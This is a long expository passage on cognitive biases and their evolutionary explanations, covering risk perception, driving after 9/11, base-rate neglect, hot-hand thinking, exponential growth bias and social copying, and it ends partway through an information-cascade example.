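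In the survey behind the phobia figures, 660 Czech speakers rated how afraid they would be in briefly described situations, such as hearing a snake hiss in the cellar or riding in a car whose driver loses consciousness. Two modern dangers, electricity and car accidents, caused the most fear, followed by snakes and heights. The situations weren't equally dangerous, so the ranking is weak evidence of which kind of danger people fear more readily, but these respondents clearly didn't overlook modern threats. Phobias may be different because they affect a small minority, whose fears needn't match other people's.

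### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

People can fear the right things and still misjudge how common they are. When they judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, known as the availability heuristic, their accuracy depends on where the examples come from.

Suppose a type of accident kills one person in a million each year. In a band of 150 people, it would kill someone about once in 6,700 years, so almost nobody would ever see a case. In a world of 8 billion people, it would kill 8,000 a year, and the news could report about 22 cases a day.

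Someone who has lived in a band of 150 people for 40 years has observed 6,000 person-years of life (150 × 40). If they can remember one death from falling out of a tree, the yearly risk is probably around one in 6,000, although a single case gives only a rough estimate. If they can remember five drownings and one fall, drowning is probably more common. The rule works because every case comes from the same small group, living in the same place as the person judging the risk. It fails for deaths in the news, which come from a much larger population. If 8,000 deaths a year occurred among 150 acquaintances, each acquaintance would have to die more than 50 times a year. People don't make this mistake literally, but they do remember the victims more easily than the size of the population they came from.

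News editors also choose unusual deaths to report. In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted deaths reported in two American newspapers. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about deaths from disease.

In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and their colleagues studied how people estimate the number of deaths from different causes. They told participants how many Americans died each year from one cause, such as road accidents, and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 others. Participants had a fair idea of which causes killed more people, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated dramatic causes relative to quiet ones. They judged that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as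 many, and that homicide killed about as many as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. They judged tornadoes to be deadlier than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people.

People with only a vague idea of how many deaths each cause is responsible for tend to guess closer to the middle, so they overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones even without dramatic news. Memorable news could explain why people also overestimate deaths from dramatic causes. In 2005, Ralph Hertwig, Thorsten Pachur and Stephanie Kurzenhäuser tested both explanations by asking German participants which of two risks killed more people. A model in which people recall cases among their family, friends and acquaintances fitted the answers about as well as one in which they have a rough sense of the overall frequencies and guess towards the middle. Neither model assumes that the news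 has distorted people's memories.

Daniel Benjamin and William Dougan raised another objection in 1997, when they reanalysed the 1978 data. They argued that people know most about the risks facing their own age group, and that the estimates look much less biased when compared with those risks. For example, a student who thinks accidents kill more people than strokes is wrong about the country as a whole, but accidents do kill more students than strokes do.

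The availability heuristic still works for judging what happens to people like oneself, the question it suits best. It fails when the examples come from the whole world. This change in the source of examples is as clear as any in the study of evolutionary mismatch, and it would mislead people whether they evolved the heuristic or learned it.

### Learning odds from experience

People usually learn too little about rare events from their own experience, though they may hear too much about them in the news. In 2004, Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered people a choice between 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 32 points, which is worth 3.2 points on average. Of those who read this description, 48 per cent chose the gamble. Others saw only two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see how many points it gave before making one choice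 that counted. Only 20 per cent of them chose the gamble.

Most people stopped after a few presses, which largely explains the difference. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of seven) of never seeing the 32 points, and would then have no reason to choose it.

In 2018, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined studies of this kind, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Choices from description and from experience differed by about 10 percentage points on average, with a gap of about 20 points when one option was safe and about 7 when both were risky. Small samples were the main cause, but a smaller gap remained even when the outcomes people saw matched the true probabilities. The effect is reliable, but on average much smaller than the first experiments suggested.

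Driving shows how experience can mislead people about a real danger. In 2001, about one American in 7,000 died on the roads. At that rate, more than 99 per cent of people would survive 50 years of traffic, and nearly all of them would have found driving safe in their own experience. Flying is safer still, but most people know about plane crashes only from descriptions. A person can therefore worry too little about driving and too much about flying, even while learning correctly from everything they have seen and read.

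People can't unlearn an exaggerated fear through experience if the fear stops them from getting any more. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) show this in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, using a model of a fox that digs in burrows. Each burrow contains either a rabbit, worth one unit, or a badger, worth minus one. A quarter of the burrows contain badgers in good areas, and three quarters do in bad areas. The fox begins by thinking both kinds of area equally likely. If it meets a badger first, it raises the chance that the area is bad to 75 per cent and keeps digging. If it then meets a second, the chance rises to 90 per cent and it stops digging permanently, which is the best policy given what it knows.

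After 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of the foxes in good areas wrongly believed that their area was probably bad. Only 0.2 per cent of those in bad areas made the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too bold keeps digging and learns that its area is bad. Someone who gives up flying after one terrifying flight is like a fox that stops digging after bad luck, and will never have the dull flights that might have reassured them. This source of excess fear is separate from the unequal consequences of misses and false alarms, and it can arise without any change in the environment. The model doesn't show how many people's fears begin this way.

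### Driving instead of flying after 11 September 2001

Psychologists call an unlikely event that kills many people at once a dread risk. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, including 246 passengers and crew on the four hijacked planes. In 2004, Gigerenzer proposed that the attacks also led to additional road deaths, because many Americans who were afraid to fly drove instead.

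After the September 11 attacks, Americans flew 20 per cent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 per cent fewer in November and 12 per cent fewer in December. Over those three months they drove nearly 3 per cent more, and the increase was largest on rural interstate highways, which people use for long journeys. Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month of 2001 with the average for that month over the previous five years. The numbers were close to the average until August and above it from October to December. He estimated about 350 extra road deaths, more than the number of passengers and crew killed on the hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the analysis to 12 months and estimated about 1,500.

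Other researchers used different baselines and got higher figures. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan put the extra deaths in the last three months of 2001 at 1,018. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, who allowed for other influences on road deaths, estimated 327 a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all. The estimates for the same three months differ by a factor of almost three because nobody knows how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks.

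Figures on road deaths after the September 11 attacks don't show why the people died. In 2009, Jenny Su and her colleagues argued that Americans had driven no more than earlier trends would predict, but had driven worse. Road deaths rose in the Northeast, near the attacks, and so did the number of drivers in fatal crashes who were cited for alcohol or drugs. They attributed the rise in deaths to stress, not to people choosing to drive instead of fly.

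Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 by comparing regions. Road deaths had risen much more in some states than in others, and the growth in driving best explained the differences. Driving had grown somewhat more in states closer to New York, as the stress account would predict, but it had grown most where people had more highway and more cars per head, and so could more easily drive instead of flying.

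This is good evidence that extra driving caused many of the deaths, but people had reasons to drive besides fear. Airport security became slower and more tiresome, and Blalock and his colleagues estimated in another study that baggage screening alone reduced passenger numbers by about 6 per cent.

Later attacks had mixed effects. After bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no increase in driving or road deaths. After the London bombings of July 2005, people used the Underground less and cycled more. Peter Ayton, Samantha Murray and James Hampton estimated 214 additional cycling casualties over six months, an increase of about 15 per cent, and found no increase in car accidents. Avoiding a dread risk is therefore dangerous only when people switch to something riskier, which depends on what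 other transport they have.

### Is it reasonable to dread disasters?

Nicolai Bodemer, Azzurra Ruggeri and Mirta Galesic argued in 2013 that, from the point of view of a group, it may be sensible to give deaths more weight when they happen together. In their simulations, a disaster reduced a population more over time than a steady danger that killed the same number of people, especially if the victims were young. The extra weight can look like a bias because a death in a plane crash is no worse for the victim than a death on the road.

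Losing many people at once shrinks a small band more than losing the same number gradually, because people who die earlier have fewer children. Suppose a band of 150 would grow by 2 per cent a year without these losses. If it loses three people every year, it stays at 150. If it instead loses 30 people at once, it falls to 120 and recovers to only about 146 after ten years, although the total loss is the same. The danger may be greater than this, since the 120 survivors might include too few adults to feed or defend the rest.

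In nine experiments published in 2012, Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found that people feared a risk that could kill 100 people more than one that could kill 10, but feared one that could kill 1,000 no more than one that could kill 100. People keep up active contact with roughly 100 others, so their fear may have evolved to respond to threats to a group of that size. Another possible explanation is that people find it hard to imagine the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000.

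Even if this concern for the group is sound, it doesn't justify driving instead of flying. The attacks killed about one American in 100,000, which did not threaten the population's survival, and driving doesn't protect anyone else from terrorists.

Another defence of fear is that it expresses values that death counts leave out. In 1987, Slovic reported that experts' risk judgements closely followed the number of deaths an activity caused, while other people also cared about whether it could cause a catastrophe, whether those exposed had agreed to it and whether they had any control. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities, but the experts ranked it twentieth. Many of the non-experts knew that it killed few people in an ordinary year. They were using a broader idea of risk, so better statistics would not have shown them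 to be wrong.

Some people who refused to fly after the September 11 attacks may have thought it worse to be murdered than to die in an accident, or accepted more danger in return for being at the wheel. The choice could also have been prudent, since nobody knew then whether there would be more hijackings. But Sivak and Flannagan calculated that attacks on the same scale would have had to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving. People who drove because they wanted to arrive alive, and who didn't expect attacks nearly that often, chose the more dangerous way to travel.

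## Chances, streaks and growth

After the September 11 attacks, travellers had to guess how likely another hijacking was, but people also make mistakes when they have all the figures they need. A doctor may know exactly how accurate a test is and still misread its result, a gambler may see patterns in the spins of a fair wheel, and a borrower may know the interest rate but not how fast the debt will grow. Evolutionary psychologists have detailed explanations for the first two mistakes but much less to say about the third.

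### What a positive test means

Suppose that 1 per cent of the women who attend a breast cancer screening have the disease. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers, a figure doctors call its sensitivity, and gives a false positive for 9.6 per cent of women without cancer. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer:

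(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is a little under 8 per cent, but many people say it is about 80. They confuse it with the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, and so neglect the base rate, the 1 per cent of women who have the disease. The table shows the results for 1,000 women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
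|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative test | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, which is again 7.8 per cent. Most positive results are false because there are 99 times as many healthy women as women with cancer.

A positive result from the same test can therefore be much more reliable in one place than in another. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid Covid test that detects 80 per cent of infections and gives a false positive for 2 per cent of uninfected people. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, only 2 per cent of positive results are correct, compared with 82 per cent if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected. A school that tests every pupil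 when few people are infected should therefore trust a positive result less than a clinic that tests people during an outbreak.

Medical training does not reliably prevent the error. In an earlier study of 160 gynaecologists, 79 per cent failed to solve a breast cancer problem like the one above. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems, all stated in percentages, to 30 physicians from two German hospitals and 56 students. Between 65 and 93 per cent of participants got each problem wrong. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The 19 specialists and senior doctors did better than the 11 doctors in training, but both groups were small.

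### Percentages or counts

In 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that much of the difficulty comes from the percentages. For most of human history, people learned how common things were by meeting cases one at a time. A healer who had seen 103 people with a certain rash, 8 of whom became gravely ill, could judge the next case from those two numbers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call counts gathered this way natural frequencies. Someone who has them doesn't need to know the base rate, because the counts already reflect how rare the illness is.

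Natural frequencies also make the arithmetic easier. With percentages, a person has to work out the share of women without cancer, do two multiplications, add the products and divide, whereas with natural frequencies they only have to add 8 and 95 and divide 8 by the result. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people problems in both formats, people solved 16 per cent of those in percentages and 46 per cent of those in natural frequencies.

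Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made a stronger evolutionary claim, that selection built a specialised mechanism for reasoning about frequencies. Samuels, Stich and Bishop quote their "Frequentist Hypothesis" in *Ending the Rationality Wars*. It proposes that some of our reasoning mechanisms follow parts of probability theory, but take frequencies as input and produce frequencies as output. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's argument from arithmetic does not depend on such a specialised mechanism.

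Cosmides and Tooby tested their hypothesis on a problem that researchers had put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. About 50 healthy people will test positive for every person with the disease, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having it. Only 18 per cent of the Harvard group gave an answer close to this, and 45 per cent put the chance at 95 per cent. When Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the problem in frequencies, 76 per cent of their participants got it right.

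However, they had changed more than the format. The original question didn't say whether the test detects every case or explain the term "false positive rate". The new version made both clear in plain words and asked people to imagine a random sample of 1,000 Americans. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez also pointed out that people could get the right answer of 2 per cent by the wrong method, dividing the one sick person by the 50 false positives.

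In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled the results of 35 papers that compared natural frequencies with percentages or similar formats. They estimated that in a standard experiment 4 per cent of people solve the problem with percentages and 24 per cent with natural frequencies (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 40 per cent). Natural frequencies clearly help, but about three in four people still get the wrong answer, which is surprising if natural selection shaped the mind to handle this kind of information.

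People who are good with numbers do better in both formats. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, studied 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who scored high in numeracy. McDowell and Jacobs found that natural frequencies helped both groups, raising success from about 4 to 26 per cent among less numerate people and from about 15 to 51 per cent among more numerate people. The less numerate gained fewer percentage points but improved more relative to their starting rate.

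Counts help much less when a patient takes a second test, because working out the new chance of cancer means turning them back into percentages. Suppose all 103 women with a positive result repeat the test, and its errors on the two occasions are independent. Of the 8 women with cancer, 80 per cent, or about 6, test positive again. Of the 95 without cancer, 9.6 per cent, or about 9, do too. The chance of cancer after two positive results is therefore about 6 in 15, or 40 per cent.

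*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) tested 167 medical students and 162 psychology students on both problems, with a virus in place of cancer. With natural frequencies, 36.2 per cent solved the one-test problem, but only 4.9 per cent solved the two-test problem. The same students also saw the figures as odds. Someone in this population has odds of 10 to 990 of being infected, and each positive test multiplies the first number by eight, giving 80 to 990 after one test and 640 to 990 after two. With odds, 21.6 per cent solved the one-test problem and 10.6 per cent solved the two-test problem. Natural frequencies had a smaller advantage among students who had never met such problems, which suggests that teaching explains part of the advantage.

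Training studies suggest the same. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, showed 231 South Korean medical students a 15-minute video. One version taught them to turn percentages into a tree of natural frequencies, and the other taught them to put the percentages into a formula. Immediately afterwards, both groups got about 87 per cent of multiple-choice questions right. A month later, the tree group scored 72 per cent and the formula group 68 per cent, which is not a significant difference. But among students without earlier training, the tree group scored 75 per cent and the formula group 59 per cent. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial had begun, so the result needs to be replicated. *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* reports that doing more problems can help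 about as much as light training, and that no single aid has worked consistently across tasks and groups.

### Evolved counting or visible groups

Natural frequencies replace percentages with counts, but they also show how the groups fit together. The 8 women who have cancer and a positive result are visibly part of the 103 who have a positive result. According to nested-sets theory, the whole benefit comes from seeing which group is inside which. People can then use general reasoning to do the rest, without needing an evolved mechanism for counts.

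Researchers can separate the two explanations with problems that give counts but hide how the groups fit together. A problem might say that 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, that 800 of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and that 96 of 1,000 women without cancer do. Each count refers to a different thousand women, so the reader must still factor in the base rate. If the mind had a mechanism that could use any frequency, such wording should help a lot. McDowell and Jacobs estimate that wording a percentage problem about many people instead of one person raises success by only about 2 percentage points. This counts against a mechanism that accepts every kind of frequency, which Cosmides and Tooby seem to have had in mind, but fits the view of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who expected an advantage only from counts that keep the base rate.

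Researchers can also keep the grouping and remove the counts of people. They tell participants, for example, that a woman has 1,000 chances, that she has cancer in 10 of them, and that the test is positive in 8 of those 10. Nested-sets theory predicts that this should work as well as natural frequencies. From the few studies that made the comparison, McDowell and Jacobs estimate that 40 per cent of people solved the problem with natural frequencies and 19 per cent with chances. This suggests that counts of real cases help, although people may have done worse with chances because it is odd to read that a woman has 1,000 of them.

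Diagrams show the groups whichever format the numbers are in. McDowell and Jacobs estimate that a diagram raises the success rate by 22 percentage points with percentages and 23 with natural frequencies. In a 2003 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people worked out how many of the gemstones that passed an inspection were flawless. At least 70 per cent solved versions stated as probabilities when they had a diagram like a roulette wheel. These problems used fractions such as one third, which made them easier than the cancer problem, but the results show that people can do well without counts.

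In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer found that people who reflect more did better on problems stated in natural frequencies. This suggests that people have to analyse the groups in the problem, because reflection should give little advantage if natural frequencies engage an evolved process that works automatically. A defender of the evolved process could reply that participants must still read and understand the question before any such process can begin, and that reflection may help with this step.

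On this evidence, the visible grouping and the easier arithmetic explain most of the benefit, and counts of real cases may add something. None of it shows that natural selection was responsible. Printed phrases such as "95 out of 990" also depend on written numbers, which are a recent invention. Better evidence for evolved abilities comes from studies in which people learn from events instead of reading about them. Other animals, infants and adults in societies without number words for large quantities can all judge sensibly how likely things are. But these findings support a general capacity to learn from experience, which would not favour printed counts over printed percentages.

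Haselton and colleagues classify some cases of base-rate neglect as artefacts, meaning errors that researchers cause by presenting problems in an unnatural form. This may be right about how the mind works, but doctors and patients often get their information in that form. Hefter and colleagues used percentages because clinical leaflets commonly do. A patient who misreads a percentage and becomes frightened has still made a mistake, even if she would have understood the same information in a more natural form.

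### Why expecting streaks can pay

Psychologists use the term "hot hand" for the expectation that a run of successes will continue, after basketball players who seem unable to miss. This expectation is a mistake when the sequence is truly random, but it can be useful to someone looking for food.

Suppose that a third of the trees in a forest bear fruit, and that these trees grow in clumps. After a tree with fruit, the next has a 70 per cent chance of bearing fruit, and after an empty tree the chance is 15 per cent. A forager who expects each tree to be like the last will be right 80 per cent of the time. One who knows only that most trees are empty, and so always predicts an empty tree, will be right 67 per cent of the time but will find no fruit.

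If the same trees stood in random order, the forager who expects clumps would be right only 56 per cent of the time, while always predicting an empty tree would be right 67 per cent of the time. Expecting clumps in a random sequence is harmless only when both outcomes are equally likely, as with a fair coin, because then every way of guessing is right half the time. Wilke, DeLaBruere and colleagues make this point about coins in *Hot hand thinking in children* and argue that food is rarely spread at random. Plants and animals cluster because they gain from being near one another, for example when they mate or raise their young.

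In 2009, Andreas Wilke and the anthropologist Clark Barrett tested whether people expect clumps by default. They studied American students and Shuar villagers from Ecuador, who live by hunting and gardening. According to Science News' *In the Zone*, each player of their computer game made 100 decisions about whether to stay in the same spot or move to a new one, looking for things such as fruit trees or parking spaces. The computer placed these at random, so a run of successes did not help predict the next attempt. Both groups still expected runs. The expectation was weaker only when the American students predicted coin tosses. Wilke and Barrett concluded that people expect clumps unless experience with a truly random device, such as a coin, teaches them otherwise.

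The experiment shows that the expectation is not limited to people who watch basketball or visit casinos. It does not show that the expectation is inborn, because Shuar villagers and American students both live among things that come in clumps and could have learned to expect them.

Tommy Blanchard, Wilke and Benjamin Hayden therefore studied rhesus monkeys, which also eat food that grows in patches. In their 2014 experiment, three monkeys chose between options on a screen, and the researchers varied how often the winning option repeated. The monkeys did better when wins came in streaks than when they tended to alternate, although a perfect learner could have exploited either pattern. The laboratory monkeys had presumably done little foraging in a forest, so they are less likely to have learned to expect streaks there.

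A simpler explanation is that animals repeat whatever has just brought a reward. Selection may have favoured this habit partly because food comes in clumps, but it would also be useful for many other reasons, and the expectation of streaks could be a by-product. The New York Times (2014) adds that the monkeys may have expected winning rectangles to come in streaks without believing that their own choices had anything to do with it. The experiment didn't test for anything like a basketball fan's belief that a player has become more accurate.

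If people are born expecting clumps, the expectation should appear early in life. Wilke and colleagues gave tablet games to 346 children aged 3 to 10, in a small town in New York State and in Berlin. The children expected clumps, and the expectation became somewhat weaker with age. This fits the idea that people start with the expectation and learn when not to use it. But the result doesn't rule out early learning, because three-year-olds have already found toys together in boxes and berries together on bushes.

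People also see patterns in random pictures. In 1997, Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold showed people grids of 100 squares, half of them filled. In a random grid, a square differs from the one before it about half the time, but people thought grids looked most random when this happened 60 to 65 per cent of the time.

The mismatch explanation also requires that the world has changed. In an earlier study, Wilke and other researchers mapped 15 kinds of resource, including geese, cows, woodland, café seats and parking spaces. Most were clumped, some were random and very few were evenly spread. Someone who finds one empty parking space has good reason to look for another nearby. Expecting clumps therefore misleads people mainly in settings designed to produce independent events, such as casinos and lotteries.

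The mistake can lose people money even when the outcomes are equally likely. Scheibehenne, Todd and Wilke, in *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, let people choose which of two sequences to predict. One was random, so nobody could beat chance. The other alternated slightly more often than a random sequence would, so predicting a change each time would win more than half the bets. Most people preferred the random sequence, and they kept expecting streaks despite plenty of feedback.

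Wilke, Scheibehenne and colleagues (2015), in *Illusionary pattern detection in habitual gamblers*, asked whether a strong tendency to see streaks might lead people to gamble. Habitual gamblers were more prone to see them than other people. They may gamble because they see patterns, but gambling may also have taught them to look for patterns, and comparing the groups at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

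Roulette players often make the opposite mistake. According to *Small samples and evolution* (2015), only about 15 per cent of players who have just seen a streak of six or more ignore it when they place their next bet. In 2005, Rachel Croson and James Sundali analysed security video from a casino and found that most players bet on a change after long runs. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of red on a fair wheel makes black more likely. The fallacy is hard to explain if people expect all events to come in clumps. In 2004, Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer found both errors in the same people, who expected the colour to change after a run but became more confident in their own guesses after several correct ones. People's expectations therefore depend on what they think is producing the events, and the experience of clumped food explains only some of those expectations.

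### Were the basketball players right?

The best-known evidence that the hot hand is an illusion comes from a 1985 study by Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky. In one part, 26 college players each took about 100 shots from a distance at which they scored roughly half the time. The researchers compared how often each player scored after several hits in a row and after several misses in a row. They found almost no difference and concluded that fans and players were seeing streaks in chance results.

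Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed in a 2018 paper that this method has a hidden bias. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times, looks only at the flips that immediately follow a head, and records the share that are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
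| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | 0 | none |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | none |

Two of the sequences have no flip after a head, so they give no share. The average of the other six is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6, which is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Across all the sequences, four of the eight flips after a head are heads, as expected with a fair coin. The average of the shares is lower because it counts the six sequences equally, even though HHH has two flips after a head and THH has only one.

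Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that if a basketball player takes 100 shots and makes half of them purely by chance, the hit rate after three hits should on average be about 8 percentage points lower than the hit rate after three misses. A player who shoots equally well after three hits and three misses is therefore showing a hot hand. Correcting for this bias raised the average difference in the 1985 data from about 3 percentage points to more than 10.

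After the correction, basketball is no longer a good example of an expectation of streaks that has stopped working, though fans may still overestimate how large or common streaks are. The studies of Shuar villagers and children are better evidence of the bias, because the researchers knew the sequences in those games were random.

### Straight lines through growing curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in each period. A debt of $1,000 at 20 per cent annual interest, with no repayments, grows to $1,200 after one year. Someone who adds $200 for every further year will expect to owe $3,000 after ten years, but the debt will be $6,192, because the lender also charges interest on the unpaid interest.

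In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend growing series of numbers and curves by intuition. Suppose an index of pollution goes from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, multiplying by about 2.7 each year. At that rate, it will reach about 22,000 after another five years. Someone who keeps adding the latest increase, 93 a year, will get 613, less than 3 per cent of the right answer. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growth processes helped.

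In 2009, Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman linked this error to household debt. American surveys had asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments, then to estimate the total repayment and the interest rate it implied. Almost everyone underestimated the rate. Someone who repays $1,200 pays interest at about 35 per cent a year, although dividing $200 by $1,000 suggests 20 per cent. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers accounted for income and education.

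The furniture question may not measure a misunderstanding of growth, however. The borrower repays part of the loan every month and owes only about $542 on average. Someone who noticed this but ignored compounding would divide $200 by $542 and get 37 per cent, which is close to the truth. People who say 20 per cent have forgotten the repayments. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans about compound growth directly and paid them for accurate answers. They estimated in 2016 that about a third of people ignored compounding completely, and that people with a stronger bias had fewer assets. Both studies are correlational, so they don't show how much debt the error causes.

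Infections can grow even faster than debts. If 1,000 people have a disease and cases grow by 26 per cent a day, there will be about a million cases after 30 days. Someone who expects 260 new cases every day will predict 8,800. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast studied Americans during the spread of Covid in March 2020. Participants described the past growth in cases as closer to a straight line than it was, overestimating growth in the early days and underestimating it in the later ones. When the researchers helped people to avoid this error, support for social distancing increased.

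The evolutionary explanation has much less support for exponential growth than for streaks. One could argue that people's ancestors seldom saw anything grow exponentially for long, because plants and animals soon run short of food or space. A straight line is also a good approximation over short periods. Something that grows by 5 per cent a year will have grown by 15.8 per cent after three years, and a straight-line projection gives 15 per cent. After 30 years it will be 4.3 times its original size, and the projection gives only 2.5 times. This explanation is plausible, but it lacks evidence like the Shuar and monkey experiments. People who grow up seeing mostly steady changes could learn to expect straight lines without natural selection playing any part. Repeated multiplication is also hard to do in one's head, which would cause the same error in any environment.

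Research on how people without schooling think about numbers casts further doubt on the idea that humans are born to think linearly. In 2008, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words, to place quantities along a line. They tended to space them by ratio, so that the step from 1 to 2 was as large as the step from 2 to 4. Exponential growth should look regular to someone who thinks this way, since every period multiplies the quantity by the same ratio. However, the researchers didn't ask anyone to predict growth.

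As with screening tests, the error depends partly on how the information is presented. In 2020, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele asked people about measures that would slow an epidemic from 26 per cent growth a day to 9 per cent. Most greatly underestimated how many cases this would prevent. They did better when told that cases would double every eight days instead of every three, and asked how much time the measures would gain. Growing from 1,000 cases to a million takes about ten doublings, so the measures would gain about 50 days (80 minus 30), which people can work out with simple arithmetic.

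## Following others and arguing in groups inside large institutions

A borrower who can't work out how fast a debt will grow can ask a neighbour who has had the same loan, or notice that most people in the street avoid the lender. Copying others saves effort and can give a better answer than the copier would reach alone, but how much better depends on how the others decided.

### Copying the majority, the successful and the respected

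Suppose seven villagers have each tried two remedies for fever, and each has a two in three chance of having picked the better one. A newcomer who copies one villager at random will be right 67 per cent of the time. One who copies the majority will be right 83 per cent of the time, because four or more people seldom make the same mistake separately. But if six of the villagers copied the seventh, their unanimous advice is right only 67 per cent of the time. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals*, write that for copying the majority to work well, each person must do better than chance and decide independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

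A young hunter who can't judge arrows can copy whoever brings home the most meat. Where success is hard to see, people may use respect as a sign of it. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that people evolved to defer to those whom others admire, in return for the chance to learn from them. Admiration is a useful cue only if some of the admirers have judged for themselves. Some people must also learn at first hand, or there would be nothing new to copy. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* describes a tournament between learning strategies in which most of the winners mixed copying the successful with individual learning.

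Copying successful people becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows, because the best record is more likely to be due to luck. If 1,000 fund managers each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will beat it ten years in a row. With ten managers, the chance is about 1 per cent.

In evolutionary models, selection often favours conformist copying, in which people are disproportionately likely to join a majority. If 70 per cent of a group does something, a conformist newcomer has more than a 70 per cent chance of doing it too. In the simulations of *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, it evolved under most conditions. The evidence that people copy this way is mixed. Morgan and colleagues think recent studies support it, while *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* questions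 whether there is strong evidence for it. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found that people copy others less than would benefit them.

People may also learn whom to copy. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, had people choose repeatedly between coloured squares while seeing what others chose. For some participants the majority usually chose the better square, and for others the minority did. When participants then saw new squares, 92 per cent of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30 per cent of the second. A fixed rule for copying the majority would not produce this difference, though natural selection could still have shaped the ability to learn.

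The villagers tested the remedies themselves and soon saw the results. But loan officers at different banks may all rely on one credit rating, and doctors may all have learned from one textbook, so their agreement can be a single judgement repeated many times. It is unclear how independently people in ancestral groups judged, since members of a small band presumably influenced one another a lot. However, Van Vugt and colleagues describe hunter-gatherer societies as having no hierarchy and little division of labour, which probably let more of their members test things for themselves.

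Large populations also make it harder to tell how many people hold an opinion. Morgan and colleagues calculate that if 26 per cent of people do one thing three times as often as the other 74 per cent do the alternative, the minority's behaviour makes up 51 per cent of what an observer sees. Someone who counts online posts instead of the people writing them will mistake this minority for a majority.

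### How a crowd can settle on the wrong answer

An information cascade begins when it makes sense for people to ignore their own information and copy those who went before. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly.

Suppose several bankers decide in turn whether to lend to a firm. Each has a private hint about the firm that is right two times in three. Each can also see what earlier bankers decided, but not their hints. The first banker follows her hint, so everyone can tell what it was. If the second banker's hint agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out, and he follows his own.

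A third banker who sees two refusals therefore knows that both hints were bad. Even if her own hint is good, it is outnumbered two to one, so she refuses. Because she would have refused with either hint, the fourth banker learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after that.

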